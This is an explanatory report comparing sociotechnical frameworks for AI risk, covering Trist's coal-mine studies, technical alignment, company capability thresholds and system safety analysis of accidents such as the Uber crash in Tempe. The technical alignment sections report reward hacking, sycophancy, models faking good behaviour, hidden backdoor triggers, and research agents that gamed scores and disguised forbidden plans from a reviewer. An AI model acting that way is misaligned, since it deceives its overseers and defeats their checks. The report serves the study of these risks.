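# Sociotechnical frameworks for AI risk: where AI safety and AI ethics locate harm, and what each does about it

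## What a sociotechnical view of AI risk is

A sociotechnical system is a technology together with the people, organisations, rules and incentives that determine how it behaves in use. In a sociotechnical view of AI risk, safety and danger are properties of that whole system. A purely technical view covers only the model, including its training data, code and test scores. The sociotechnical view has supporters in two research fields, AI safety and AI ethics. AI safety grew around accidents, misuse and loss of control of increasingly capable AI, and AI ethics grew around fairness, accountability, transparency and the social effects of deployed systems. The supporters disagree on many points, including where harm begins.

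A kitchen smoke alarm illustrates the idea. It works as designed, but it goes off whenever someone fries onions, so after a week the tenant takes the battery out. The flat now has no fire protection, even though a bench test would find nothing wrong with the alarm. Explaining this requires knowing how sensitive the alarm is, but also where the landlord put it, what the tenant cooks and whether anyone ever comes to check.

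### The coal mines

The word "sociotechnical" comes from British coal mining. Eric Trist, a founding member of the Tavistock Institute of Human Relations in London, told the story in *The evolution of socio-technical systems* (1981). In 1949 the newly nationalised industry was adding machines, but productivity was not keeping pace. Miners were leaving for the factories, and absenteeism among those who stayed averaged 20%. Ken Bamforth, a former miner on a Tavistock fellowship, went back to his old colliery in South Yorkshire and found that the men on a new seam, the Haighmoor, were working in an unusual way.

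Mechanisation had brought "longwall" mining to most pits, with large crews, one task per man, and supervisors to coordinate the work. In the Haighmoor seam, small groups swapped roles and shifts and worked with very little supervision. Absence was low, accidents were rare and output was high. The men had revived a practice from before mechanisation and adapted it to a more mechanised pit. Trist concluded that machinery did not determine how work had to be organised, and that results depended on how well the people and the equipment fitted each other. He proposed treating the workplace as a "socio-technical system".

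The Haighmoor was one striking case, but better evidence came later from Durham. In *Alternative Work Organizations*, Trist, Higgin and colleagues compared two coal faces there, in the same seam at neighbouring pits, with the same cutting technology and similar geology. The 38 men on the "conventional" face worked in 14 groups, each with its own task and pay. The 41 men on the "composite" face worked as a single team, rotated through the tasks and split one payment equally.

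On the conventional face, cuttermen were paid by the yard and fillers by the ton, so each group hurried through its own task and left a mess for the next. The next group got extra pay for clearing up, so it had no reason to object. Men on the conventional face spent about a third of their working time on jobs that did not advance the production cycle, compared with 0.5% on the composite face. They also missed 20.0% of possible shifts, compared with 8.2% on the composite face. After adjustment for its poorer haulage, the conventional face reached 78% of its estimated potential output, while the composite face reached 95%.

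The comparison covered one face of each kind, and Trist and colleagues claimed to have found the direction of the effect, not its size. The two faces also differed in pay as well as in teamwork. When the researchers compared two composite faces under the same pay agreement, the one with freer rotation came out ahead by only two or three percentage points. It is therefore hard to say how much of the first gap was due to teamwork and how much to pay. This hardly matters for the sociotechnical claim, because pay is as much a part of the social side as teamwork is, and much the same equipment gave very different results when the social side changed.

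### What the word means in AI policy

The term has since spread through management studies, computing and the sociology of science, and has gained new meanings. Brian Chen and Jacob Metcalf, writing for the research institute Data & Society, try to define it for lawmakers in *A Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy* (2024). They present sociotechnical analysis as a complement to technical analysis, which is still needed to find out whether the code works. Under this approach, developers remain responsible for a system's effects after its release, and the organisations that deploy it and the regulators who oversee it are responsible too.

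Chen and Metcalf also complain that official documents often leave "sociotechnical" undefined and that some technologists use the word to dismiss problems they find too difficult. In *The Sociotechnical Turn in AI Governance* (2025), Mehrotra, De Winkel and colleagues sort its uses in AI research into three groups. Some researchers borrow the vocabulary to make a technical product look legitimate, others try to change how people build and deploy AI, and a third group uses the idea to question who holds power over the technology. The review is preliminary and doesn't count how common each use is, but it gives readers reason not to rely on the label alone.

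### Harm, hazard, risk and accident

In this report, harm means damage to people or to what they value, including their rights and livelihoods. A hazard is a state of a system that could lead to harm under some conditions but has not yet done so, such as a smoke alarm with no battery. An accident is an unintended event that causes harm, such as a fire that injures people because the alarm did not sound. Risk combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be.

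An AI system can cause harm without an accident. For example, a lender's model can harm reliable borrowers from one district by turning them down, even when every component works as designed.

Safety is harder to define than any of these. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), whose title refers to a common accuracy score for classifiers, separates safety from risk management. A risk manager tries to reduce the probability of a loss below a tolerable level. A safety engineer who calls a system safe claims that no foreseen state of the system and its surroundings leads to a loss. Nobody can prove such a claim outright, but a single counterexample refutes it. For example, a landlord who manages risk may accept that one alarm in a hundred is dead, while a safety engineer would treat any foreseeable reason for tenants to remove the batteries as a design flaw.

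*Unsafe at any AUC* goes further and dismisses claims about the safety of a component, without a context of use, as mere "technical artifice". That seems slightly too strong, because a bench test that finds a dead sensor shows that the alarm will fail in any kitchen. A passed test, though, is little evidence of safety until someone knows where the alarm will hang.

### Two research fields

AI safety began with the worry that AI systems could one day endanger people on a large scale and that their makers could lose control of them. *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (Dean, Gilbert and colleagues, 2021) connects this worry to older speculation about a "technological singularity", when machine capability escapes human control, and to the spread of machine learning into critical infrastructure. The computer scientist Stuart Russell and the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the worry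 academic credibility. In 2021 the field still had no independent conference. Its institutions were online forums, forecasting platforms, prize competitions, and research groups in AI companies and non-profits, according to a talk by Shazeda Ahmed of UCLA summarised in *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (Valenzuela and Harding, 2024). Many of these had close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Bias, misinformation and privacy stayed at the margins of the field, according to *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), which argues for judging every effort to prevent harm from AI on its merits.

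AI ethics started from harm that people could already point to. Dean and colleagues trace its most technical branch, fair machine learning, to the observation that a model can predict accurately and still lead to bad decisions about people. Data mining researchers had been writing about bias for years when the news organisation ProPublica published *Machine Bias*, an investigation of racial inequality in software for pretrial detention decisions. Lawyers argued that such systems could break anti-discrimination law. A workshop on fairness, accountability and transparency grew into a conference, established in 2017 and now called FAccT, that brought legal scholars and social scientists together with computer scientists. Its members tend to think that people with little power are the first to notice when a technology is doing damage, and that their testimony therefore counts.

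The AI safety and AI ethics communities have clashed over priorities and solutions, but *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* also finds significant overlap in the outcomes they want. How separate the two communities are is an empirical question.

### "AI safety on whose terms?"

In July 2023 the philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, argued in *AI safety on whose terms?* that only "a sociotechnical approach can truly limit current and potential dangers of advanced AI" (Lazar and Nelson, 2023). They observed that large AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in AI safety while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harm from existing products. The British government had just put £100 million into a taskforce on the most capable models. Money and attention were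 going to a research programme whose technical agenda, in their view, could not answer the critical questions.

The word "only" makes this a strong claim. The coal faces support a weaker one, that social organisation can change what a machine delivers, but a technical fix may still sometimes be enough. An alarm that could distinguish frying from fire would solve the tenant's problem without rental market reform, although its designer would first have to find out why people were removing the batteries. Lazar puts the point more modestly elsewhere. His lab's note, *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science*, describes the article as a call for more sociotechnical work. At the November 2023 Stanford workshop that Valenzuela and Harding report on, he wanted deep technical research combined with an equally serious understanding of incentives and power. This position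 is easier to defend, and few engineers would object to it in principle.

The question in the title is harder to settle by compromise. Someone has to decide which harms count as safety problems and how much of each is tolerable. An engineer who fears losing control of a future model would probably write a very different research agenda from a claimant whose benefits a faulty system stopped last month. At present, the engineer is far more likely to be asked to write one.

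### How to compare frameworks

A framework here is a set of assumptions about where harm arises, together with the methods and remedies that follow from them. Frameworks are awkward to compare because the people who work within them rarely state these assumptions. As a precedent, Dean and colleagues compare AI safety, fair machine learning and "human-in-the-loop autonomy" (robots and control systems that work around people) on four axes: value, or what a field regards as merit; optimization, or how its models relate to the real world; consensus, or how its members reach agreement and whom they include; and failure, or what they do when the design falls short.

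| Axis | AI safety | Fair machine learning | Human-in-the-loop autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value | The system learns what people want | Decisions meet a stated standard of fairness | Operators keep precise control |
| Optimization | Set incentives that lead to the desired end | Correct individual classifications | Calculate every state the machine could reach and avoid the bad ones |
| Consensus | Expert forecasts | Debate across disciplines, with affected people | Certification by engineers and regulators |
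| Failure | Design the system to be provably beneficial | Let people contest and revise the system | Keep the system stable, with backups |

They apply the axes to consumer drones, comparing three specialists who would all say they were working on safe drones. A control engineer considers only the drone and the people near it, and looks for a guarantee that they will not collide. An AI safety researcher worries, before deployment, that a swarm might misread what people intend. A fair machine learning researcher asks whom the camera will identify and on what training data, and may conclude that nobody should use the drone for surveillance at all.

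The description of AI safety is dated, because by the time of the Stanford workshop much of the discussion was about tuning language models on people's ratings of their answers. The axes also describe research cultures and do not specify who has to carry out a remedy. Five plainer questions address that gap, and the Durham study provides an example answer to each.

1. What do researchers study? In Durham, a crew and its equipment as one unit.
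2. Where does harm arise? In a division of tasks and pay that led each group to make work for the next.
3. What counts as evidence? A matched comparison of absence, delays and output.
4. What is the remedy? One self-regulating team with shared pay.
5. Who must act? The National Coal Board and the miners' union.

The fifth question is easy to forget, but its answer decided the outcome in Durham. By Trist's account, the Board did not dispute the results, but it had other priorities, chiefly closing uneconomic pits and keeping the union's support, and did not adopt the idea. The union's national executive never replied to the Institute.

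Seven frameworks for AI risk give different answers to these questions:

- Technical alignment is the effort to make a model's behaviour match what its designers intend, mainly through training and testing.
- System safety is an engineering discipline that treats safety as a property of a whole sociotechnical system, and a laboratory at Delft University of Technology applies it to AI in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025).
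- Researchers in fairness and justice ask whose interests an AI system serves and who pays for its mistakes.
- Evaluation in use adds tests of how people interact with a model, and of the wider effects, to tests of the model alone, as in a scheme by Laura Weidinger and colleagues that appears in Data & Society's *Why AI Safety Requires a Sociotechnical Approach* (2024).
- Participatory alignment means letting affected people or the public help choose the values that a model follows.
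- Structural risk is harm that comes from competition, incentives or cumulative social change, without a malfunction or a malicious user.
- Societal resilience is society's capacity to avoid, withstand and repair harm from AI that is already available.

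## Technical alignment: harm from a model that does not do what its designers intended

Researchers in technical alignment look for the source of harm in the model itself. Their answers to the five questions are short.

1. What do they study? A model, the objective it learns from and its behaviour in tests.
2. Where does harm arise? In the gap between what the designers wanted and what the model learned to do.
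3. What counts as evidence? Scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), simulated attacks, and comparisons of a model before and after a change in its training.
4. What is the remedy? Better objectives and better training, with stronger safeguards for models that have dangerous abilities.
5. Who must act? The developer.

### Five problems for a cleaning robot

The framework's founding list of problems is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016). At the time, much of the public discussion of AI accidents was about superintelligent machines with badly chosen goals. Amodei, Olah and colleagues thought this invited needless speculation, and asked instead what could go wrong with ordinary machine learning. They defined an accident as unintended and harmful behaviour that emerges when people specify the wrong objective function, take too little care over the learning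 process or make other errors in building the system. An objective function is the formula that scores how well a system is doing, and training pushes that score up. The definition excludes harm that occurs when a model works as designed but a tired operator misreads its output.

Amodei and colleagues illustrated their five problems with an imaginary robot that cleans an office:

- **Negative side effects:** the robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way.
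- **Reward hacking:** the robot earns reward for seeing no mess, so it disables its own vision.
- **Scalable oversight:** the robot should throw out sweet wrappers and keep a stray phone, but people have time to answer its questions only now and then.
- **Safe exploration:** the robot may experiment with ways of mopping, but it must never try a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- **Distributional shift:** habits that the robot learned in an office may be dangerous on a factory floor.

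Side effects and reward hacking come from a wrong objective. Oversight becomes a problem when the designers know the right objective but checking it often is impractical. Unsafe exploration and distributional shift can occur even with a correct objective if the model's experience is too poor or too narrow.

The list has held up fairly well. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) sorted 383 AI safety papers into eight types of risk, which included unsafe exploration and changing data, although the largest group dealt with noise and outliers in data. Its search for papers ended in November 2023. Oversight has since become more pressing because developers now expect to supervise models that are smarter than their supervisors, and Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an attempt to have language models work on that problem. System safety engineers have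 also reexamined the five problems in light of real accidents.

### The vase in numbers

An invented example shows how a technical remedy for side effects works. A robot has to carry a box across a room. It earns 20 points for delivering the box and loses one point for every second it takes. The straight route takes four seconds and breaks a vase, while the detour takes seven seconds and breaks nothing. Because the objective gives the vase no value, the straight route earns 16 points and the detour 13, so the robot takes the straight route and breaks the vase.

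Amodei and colleagues proposed a penalty for changing the environment. The robot then maximises its reward minus a weight, *w*, times the amount of change. If change is the number of objects that end up moved or broken, the straight route changes two (the box and the vase) and the detour changes one (the box). The robot can also stay where it is, which earns no reward and changes nothing.

| Weight *w* | Straight route: 16 − 2*w* | Detour: 13 − *w* | Stay put: 0 | What the robot does |
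|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 13 | 0 | Breaks the vase |
| 5 | 6 | 8 | 0 | Takes the detour |
| 15 | −14 | −2 | 0 | Nothing |

The detour scores highest for any penalty weight between 3 and 13. Below 3, saving three seconds outweighs the penalty for breaking the vase. Above 13, the penalty for moving the box exceeds the reward for delivering it, so the robot leaves the box where it is.

Choosing a weight is easy enough for one vase in a known room, but if the detour also shifts two sheets of paper, no weight makes the robot go round the vase. The detour now changes three objects and scores 13 − 3*w*, which is lower than 16 − 2*w* at every weight. Someone has to tell the robot that a vase matters more than a sheet of paper, which is the kind of item-by-item instruction that the penalty was supposed to make unnecessary.

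The designers must also decide what to compare the room with. If they compare it with the room as it was at the start, the robot has a reason to undo other people's changes, such as by moving a coffee cup that a colleague has just put down. If they compare it with the room as it would have been had the robot done nothing, the robot no longer has that reason to move the cup. But "nothing" is hard to define for a robot that is halfway through carrying a heavy box, since letting go would drop it. A spinning fan can also count as constant or as constantly changing, depending on how the designers describe the room. Amodei and colleagues raised these difficulties themselves, and wrote that such methods would not replace extensive testing or careful thought about how each deployed system might fail.

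### Training on feedback and written principles

Designers of language models rarely try to write down good behaviour as a formula. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, describe the two usual substitutes. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge a model's answers, a second model learns to predict those judgements, and training steers the first model towards answers that the second scores highly. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, an AI system does some or all of the judging, guided by a "constitution" of principles that people have written.

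Both methods save designers from having to specify a penalty for every kind of damage, such as a broken vase, but they still depend on human judgement. The people who rate answers have to recognise a good one, and the predictor has to represent their preferences accurately. If raters reward answers that flatter them, a model can learn to flatter, which is a form of reward hacking.

Training affects what a model tends to do. Developers also test what it is able to do, in case someone misuses it or the training fails. These tests extend the framework beyond accidents to misuse, since a model that helps someone build a weapon may be following that person's instructions perfectly while acting against its designers' intentions.

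### From test to threshold to safeguard

Several developers have made such tests company policy through capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a developer has said it will apply stronger safeguards. OpenAI identifies how a model could contribute to severe harm, sets a measurable threshold, and commits not to deploy a model above it until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. Its two levels are "High", for models that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical", for models that could open up new ones.

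The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives an unusually specific threshold for the automation of AI research. Version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026, has the following steps.

1. **Threat.** Models that could do the work of a large, first-rate research team might speed up AI progress so much that the other dangers in the policy develop very quickly.
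2. **Test.** Anthropic asks whether its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five. It also asks whether AI progress has doubled its pace, or soon will, for reasons that plausibly include automation.
3. **Threshold.** A "yes" to either question means that the models have crossed it.
4. **Safeguards.** Anthropic plans to log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for security threats and worrying behaviour by staff or models. It also plans ambitious security research, systematic checks of its models' alignment, and an internal team that finds more ways round its safeguards than outside bounty hunters do.
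5. **Report.** Anthropic publishes the results, and at least one independent outside party reviews them.

Doubling the pace here means fitting two normal years of progress into one. Suppose developers normally triple both their computing power and the efficiency of their algorithms each year, so that the effective scale of training grows ninefold. At double the pace, it would grow 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year. Anthropic compares the new pace with the pace it would have expected, and with the fastest it has seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI.

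The other steps are looser. Anthropic says it cannot yet give highly specific detail on which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside account of the policy, lists pursuing these safeguards among the things Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors, but Anthropic describes the underlying goals as "not hard commitments". Anthropic recommends that the industry as a whole go further, with developers showing that even the insiders with the most access, including the chief executive, could not use the models to cause a catastrophe. Training a model cannot provide that assurance, because it depends on control over an organisation. Anthropic has dropped its earlier unconditional commitments and does not promise to meet this recommendation if other developers do not.

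On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the model Astra had met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the higher level in the company's policy. Astra was the first OpenAI model to do so. Given suitable tools and access, it can find previously unknown security holes and work out how to exploit them, even on many well-defended systems, without a human directing each step. The finding obliged OpenAI to strengthen its safeguards, and the company restricted access to the model's cyber abilities.

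The thresholds do have consequences, but companies also revise them. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was already rewriting its framework in August, as Astra approached the threshold. Anthropic went through nine versions of its policy in less than three years. Some revision is reasonable, because nobody knew in 2023 what the models of 2026 would be able to do. But a company that writes its own threshold, measures its own model and can revise either the threshold or the safeguards is much less constrained than an aircraft manufacturer that needs a certificate from someone else.

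### Can AI do the alignment work?

Developers fear that tests find problems faster than researchers can fix them. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked whether AI agents could do some of the fixing. They chose ten failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong), invented facts, social bias and reward hacking. For each failure, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed a training method, tried it for about half an hour on a small open model, checked the score and repeated the process for up to 48 hours.

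A method's score on a benchmark was the share of the gap to a perfect result that it closed. For example, raising a model from 60% to 80% closes half the gap. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and Chen and colleagues combined the scores with a geometric mean so that agents couldn't win by excelling at one. With two benchmarks, closing 80% of one gap and 20% of the other scores 40%, compared with 50% under an ordinary average. A method that brings no improvement on one of its benchmarks scores zero. Chen and colleagues also excluded methods that noticeably damaged the model's general abilities or copied answers from a stronger model.

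According to Anthropic's summary, the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap. More persuasively, the leading method for each of the ten failures also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The selected methods mostly remained effective in Petri, a tool that simulates long adversarial conversations, and they kept working on models up to 4.7 times larger.

To compare the automated methods with people, Chen and colleagues paid 28 safety researchers to spend up to eight hours each on a proposal. The best automated method beat the best human proposal on all seven failures the researchers took on. For deception, the automated methods closed 85% of the gap on average, compared with 20% for the average human proposal. However, Anthropic reports that Claude's best method did only 20% better than the best human one. Each researcher had one attempt, while the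 agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, some of which will have been lucky. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both points and don't treat the result as a direct comparison.

The agents also cheated occasionally. A monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 methods, and in 26 of these an agent had resubmitted the same model, hoping to get a better score by chance. In other cases, agents imitated a benchmark's format or tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of these methods became a reported result, but the agents did not try very hard to hide what they were doing.

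In a final experiment, the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8 that lacked most of its alignment training. After 60 hours, Sonnet had closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. This is impressive for about 2,400 training examples, but Sonnet was optimising the score on Petri, which the main study had used only for testing, so a high score is weaker evidence of alignment here.

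An earlier version of the paper was titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The new title drops "Reliably" and adds "Well-characterized". The addition matters more because an agent can only improve a score that exists, and some failures are too new or too rare for anyone to have built a benchmark. Chen and colleagues also did not check whether their improvements would persist after extensive further training on other tasks.

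### Do the safeguards fail together?

Since no single method is reliable enough, developers use several at once. The benefit depends on whether the methods fail independently. In an example from Dung and Mai, ten safeguards each fail one time in ten. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion times. If the safeguards all fail under the same conditions, they fail together one time in ten, as often as a single safeguard would.

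To find out which of these is closer to the truth, Dung and Mai examined seven alignment techniques and seven conditions under which a technique might fail. Three of the techniques are cheap and fit easily into current practice: human feedback, AI feedback, and "weak-to-strong" training, in which a weaker supervisor teaches a stronger model. By their analysis, all three are vulnerable to the same five conditions:

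- The model's abilities become extreme or take a sudden leap.
- The model learns early on to fake good behaviour.
- Later training on a narrow bad task spreads into bad behaviour elsewhere.
- Judging an answer turns out to be about as hard as producing it.
- Good behaviour in training does not carry over to new situations.

Dung and Mai ran no experiments and call their analysis exploratory, so the count of five is tentative. The pattern is still plausible because the three techniques adjust the same kind of model by similar means. Other combinations look more promising in theory. Debate, in which two AI systems argue before a human judge, might expose a model that fakes good behaviour, and editing a model's internal representations might compensate for several of debate's weaknesses. Nobody has yet shown that debate works in a leading model.

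Techniques that avoid the shared weaknesses tend to be more expensive or reduce performance, so a developer in a hurry has reason to skip them. Dung and Mai call this added expense or lost performance a "safety tax". Even safeguards outside the model have a safety tax. According to Constantin, OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to its computing costs.

Dung and Mai did not analyze the social side of safety or such outside safeguards, which developers have been adding. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes training without live internet access, monitoring of models that use tools, and a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and then to release. The company says it uses these safeguards because it cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm. Network isolation and a training method probably fail for different reasons, so adding outside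 safeguards should help more than another round of feedback would.

### The case for starting with the model, and an objection

Some failures are in the model itself and occur whoever runs it. Chen and colleagues found their ten failures in open models from five makers, which anyone can download. A hospital and a bank that install the same sycophantic model will both get sycophantic answers, however well they manage their staff. Dung and Mai cite a model that researchers trained to write insecure code, which then began to misbehave in areas unrelated to code. They also cite a model that kept behaving badly whenever a hidden trigger appeared, even after standard alignment training. A careful organisation could watch for the trigger, but removing it means changing the model.

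This is a good argument that technical alignment is necessary, but the safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf thinks the field has confused what is necessary with what is enough. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023), she argues that a statement of what a system should do is a requirement, and that alignment is one kind of requirement. Safety concerns the harm a system can do *while* it meets its requirements. Her example is a self-driving car that has to get into the correct lane before a turn. The matching safety rule forbids it to cross a lane boundary if this would make another road user, travelling at a legal speed, brake, accelerate or swerve sharply (by more than 2 metres per second squared). A car could reach the correct lane every time and still cause collisions. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) makes a related criticism of safety claims for a component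 without a context of use.

A defender of technical alignment can reply that nobody intended the collisions. Amodei and colleagues had already written that designers who ask for a task usually mean the task "subject to common-sense constraints on the environment", so a car that causes crashes has failed to do what its designers wanted. They also never offered their five problems as the whole of safety, and they supported work on fairness, privacy and policy alongside their own. The reply is partly right, but someone still has to discover the constraints, and Khlaaf argues that this takes a risk assessment of the system in its surroundings. OpenAI has also conceded that even a system designed to follow human intentions could be hard to control if it far exceeded human understanding, in a proposal reported in Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

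The appeal to intentions fails when the designers wanted the harmful result or did not mind it. A lender may be content with a model that turns down reliable borrowers from one district, as long as profits hold up. Better alignment would only make the model follow the lender's wishes more closely.

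## System safety: harm from weak control across a whole organisation

A lender's model can do exactly what the lender wants and still harm people. Engineers faced a version of this problem long before AI, in accidents where every component worked as specified. System safety is the discipline that deals with such accidents. Its best-known theorist, Nancy Leveson, argues that safety depends on how equipment, operators, managers and regulators constrain one another, and that accidents happen when a constraint is missing or nobody enforces it. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies lessons from Leveson's book *Engineering a Safer World* to AI.

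Her approach gives these answers to the five questions:

1. What do engineers study? A whole sociotechnical system, from the software up to the managers and regulators who oversee it.
2. Where does harm arise? In weak control, when nobody keeps the system out of dangerous states.
3. What counts as evidence? Accident investigations, and maps of who can give orders to whom and what they can see.
4. What is the remedy? A design that makes the dangerous state impossible or, failing that, controls with feedback that works.
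5. Who must act? Designers and senior managers, with regulators above them.

### Reliable parts in an unsafe system

A component is reliable if it keeps doing what its specification requires, and a system is safe if it as a whole avoids the losses people care about. Leveson's first lesson is that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety, and *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* gives an example of each claim. AI weather forecasts for aviation are sometimes wrong, but airlines can usually tolerate the errors because crews get fresh measurements and train for sudden changes. A facial recognition system can identify people almost perfectly for someone who wants to persecute them, and making it more accurate would make it more dangerous.

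The facial recognition example is a little unfair, because few engineers would call deliberate persecution an accident. The smoke alarm that loses its battery is a clearer example, because its sensor never failed.

Leveson grants that reliability was a good proxy for safety when most accidents began with a broken part. Software has made it a worse proxy. Khlaaf explains that hardware fails at random, at rates engineers can measure, whereas software failures come from the design and can be removed only by changing it.

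### Leveson's hazard analysis, step by step

Leveson's method for finding such problems is System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA. Engineers have used it in aviation, nuclear power and NASA's space programme. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022) describes STPA as four steps that analysts repeat over the life of a system.

1. **Losses and hazards.** The people with a stake in the system say which outcomes they cannot accept. Analysts then list the hazards, meaning states of the system that would lead to such a loss in the worst surrounding conditions. For an airline, a loss is the death of passengers, and a hazard is flying too close to another aircraft. A storm is not a hazard in this sense, because no designer can prevent one.
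2. **Control structure.** Analysts draw a diagram of every controller, whether a person, a program or an organisation. It shows what each one can order and what feedback comes back.
3. **Unsafe control actions.** For each order, they ask how it could create a hazard. There are four ways: the controller doesn't give the order when it is needed, gives it when it is dangerous, gives it too early or too late, or stops it too soon or keeps it up too long.
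4. **Loss scenarios.** They ask why a controller might do any of these things. Perhaps the feedback arrives late, or the controller has a false picture of what is going on.

The second and fourth steps depend on an idea Dobbe takes from Leveson, which is that a controller needs a goal, the power to act, the ability to observe, and an accurate model of whatever it controls. Dobbe uses these conditions to explain the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud, based partly on an automated risk classification. The government had plenty of power to act, but it relied on illegitimate inputs, it had no safeguards, and its model of the process left out what a false accusation would do to a family.

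Analysts can restate a hazard as a constraint, such as a minimum distance between aircraft. STPA assigns no probabilities, because Leveson thinks nobody can know them for complex systems. This avoids false precision but leaves a manager with a long, unranked list of scenarios.

### The death in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. The software had not identified her as she crossed the road outside a crosswalk. An operator sat in the car to take over in such cases, but had been looking at a personal phone throughout the trip. Prosecutors charged the operator with negligent homicide.

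The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US transport accident investigator, also examined Uber. Raji and Dobbe's *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2020) summarises its findings: Uber's managers could review operators' behaviour after a drive, but "they rarely did so", and the NTSB judged the company's safety culture inadequate. Raji and Dobbe call this the official cause of the accident. Carl Macrae's analysis of the crash, which Ansell quotes in *The AI Two-Step*, adds gaps in safety expertise, a poor interface between human and machine, and the absence of formal safety management or regulatory requirements.

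Analysts normally use STPA before an accident, but its steps can also organise these findings. The loss is the death of a road user. The hazard is a car moving towards a person when neither the software nor the operator is ready to stop it. The software controls the car, the operator supervises the software, and managers supervise the operator. The table applies the four kinds of unsafe control action to the operator and the managers.

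| Kind of unsafe action | Operator: take over and brake | Managers: review operators and correct them |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | Does not brake when the software misses a pedestrian | Do not check on an operator who looks at a phone |
| Dangerous when given | Brakes hard on a clear road with a car close behind | Tell operators to intervene less, for smoother test data |
| Wrong time | Brakes when the car is too close to stop | Raise the problem after months of distracted driving |
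| Wrong duration | Releases the brake before the pedestrian is clear | Check new operators for a week, then stop |

The missing actions are close to what the investigators found. The other entries are invented, but an analyst would have had to consider similar possibilities before the first test drive.

The fourth step is to ask why the managers didn't act. They had the power to correct operators and could observe them, though only afterwards. They seem to have lacked the goal, since the company had a culture of treating its own safety procedures casually. They probably also lacked an accurate model, because a manager who never looks at the recordings can easily believe that operators are watching the road.

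The job also helps explain the operator's lapse, because someone who watches a machine drive for hours with almost nothing to do tends to become complacent and lose track of the situation. Leveson's fourth lesson is that operator error is a product of the operator's environment, so reprimanding one operator leaves the next one in the same position. A better fix might be for the car to sound an alarm or pull over when the operator looks away. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls such an operator a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame for a system's failure as the front of a car absorbs a collision.

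System safety engineers can agree that a better detector could also have saved the woman's life. But Uber was testing the car because its software was not yet good enough. The company knew the software would sometimes fail, so the safety of the test depended on what happened when it did.

### Three of the 2016 problems in real cases

Raji and Dobbe discuss Tempe to test Amodei and colleagues' list of five problems. They take three of the problems and look for a real case of each.

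Tempe is a case of unsafe exploration, in which a system does damage while it is still learning. So is a crash on 7 May 2016 near Williston, Florida, where a Tesla on "Autopilot" drove into a truck crossing the highway, killing the Tesla's driver. The car's vision system had not distinguished the truck's white side from a bright sky. Autopilot had what AI safety researchers call "safe interruptibility", meaning that the driver could override it at any moment, but he did nothing. The car monitored how he handled the steering wheel, which the NTSB found was not an effective way to keep him engaged. Dobbe draws two constraints from the case. The design has to prevent long periods of inattention, and the vision system must either detect predictable scenes such as a crossing truck or operate only where its errors cannot create a hazard.

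For negative side effects, Raji and Dobbe chose the Netflix Prize, a contest to improve the company's film recommendations that led to a lawsuit over the exposure of subscribers' private records. In the 2016 example, a cleaning robot breaks a vase because its designers forgot to give the vase any value. Raji and Dobbe argue that a company may know about the damage and accept it because other people suffer it. Netflix's subscribers had the power to challenge the company only because American law protects video records unusually well. STPA would identify the problem only if somebody had put subscribers' privacy on the list of losses.

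The third case, for scalable oversight, is IBM's Watson. The M. D. Anderson Cancer Center in Houston invested $62 million over five years in a Watson tool meant to advise on cancer treatment. Privacy law prevented IBM's engineers from using patient records, so they used official guidelines and journal articles instead. The tool's advice was often too general to help, and it adapted slowly. In 2018 the guidelines for lung cancer changed because of a new drug, based on results from 55 patients. Only four of them had lung cancer, too few to change Watson's recommendations. This doesn't explain why M. D. Anderson gave up on the tool, since it had done so by 2017. A related IBM project in genomics did much better because genetic data are structured and consistent, which suggests that part of Watson's trouble was an ordinary mismatch between the method and the task.

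Raji and Dobbe chose cases that fitted the definitions, and they describe the work as an initial investigation. The cases show that a purely technical account can leave out important causes of an accident, but a few cases chosen this way can't show how often that happens.

### Does the method work for machine learning?

Between June and August 2022, Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 people who manage the social and ethical risks of machine learning at six companies. Eleven were researchers, nine were analysts or advisers, eight were managers and two were engineers. After answering questions about their current practice, the participants heard a five-minute introduction to each of two methods and discussed each for about ten minutes.

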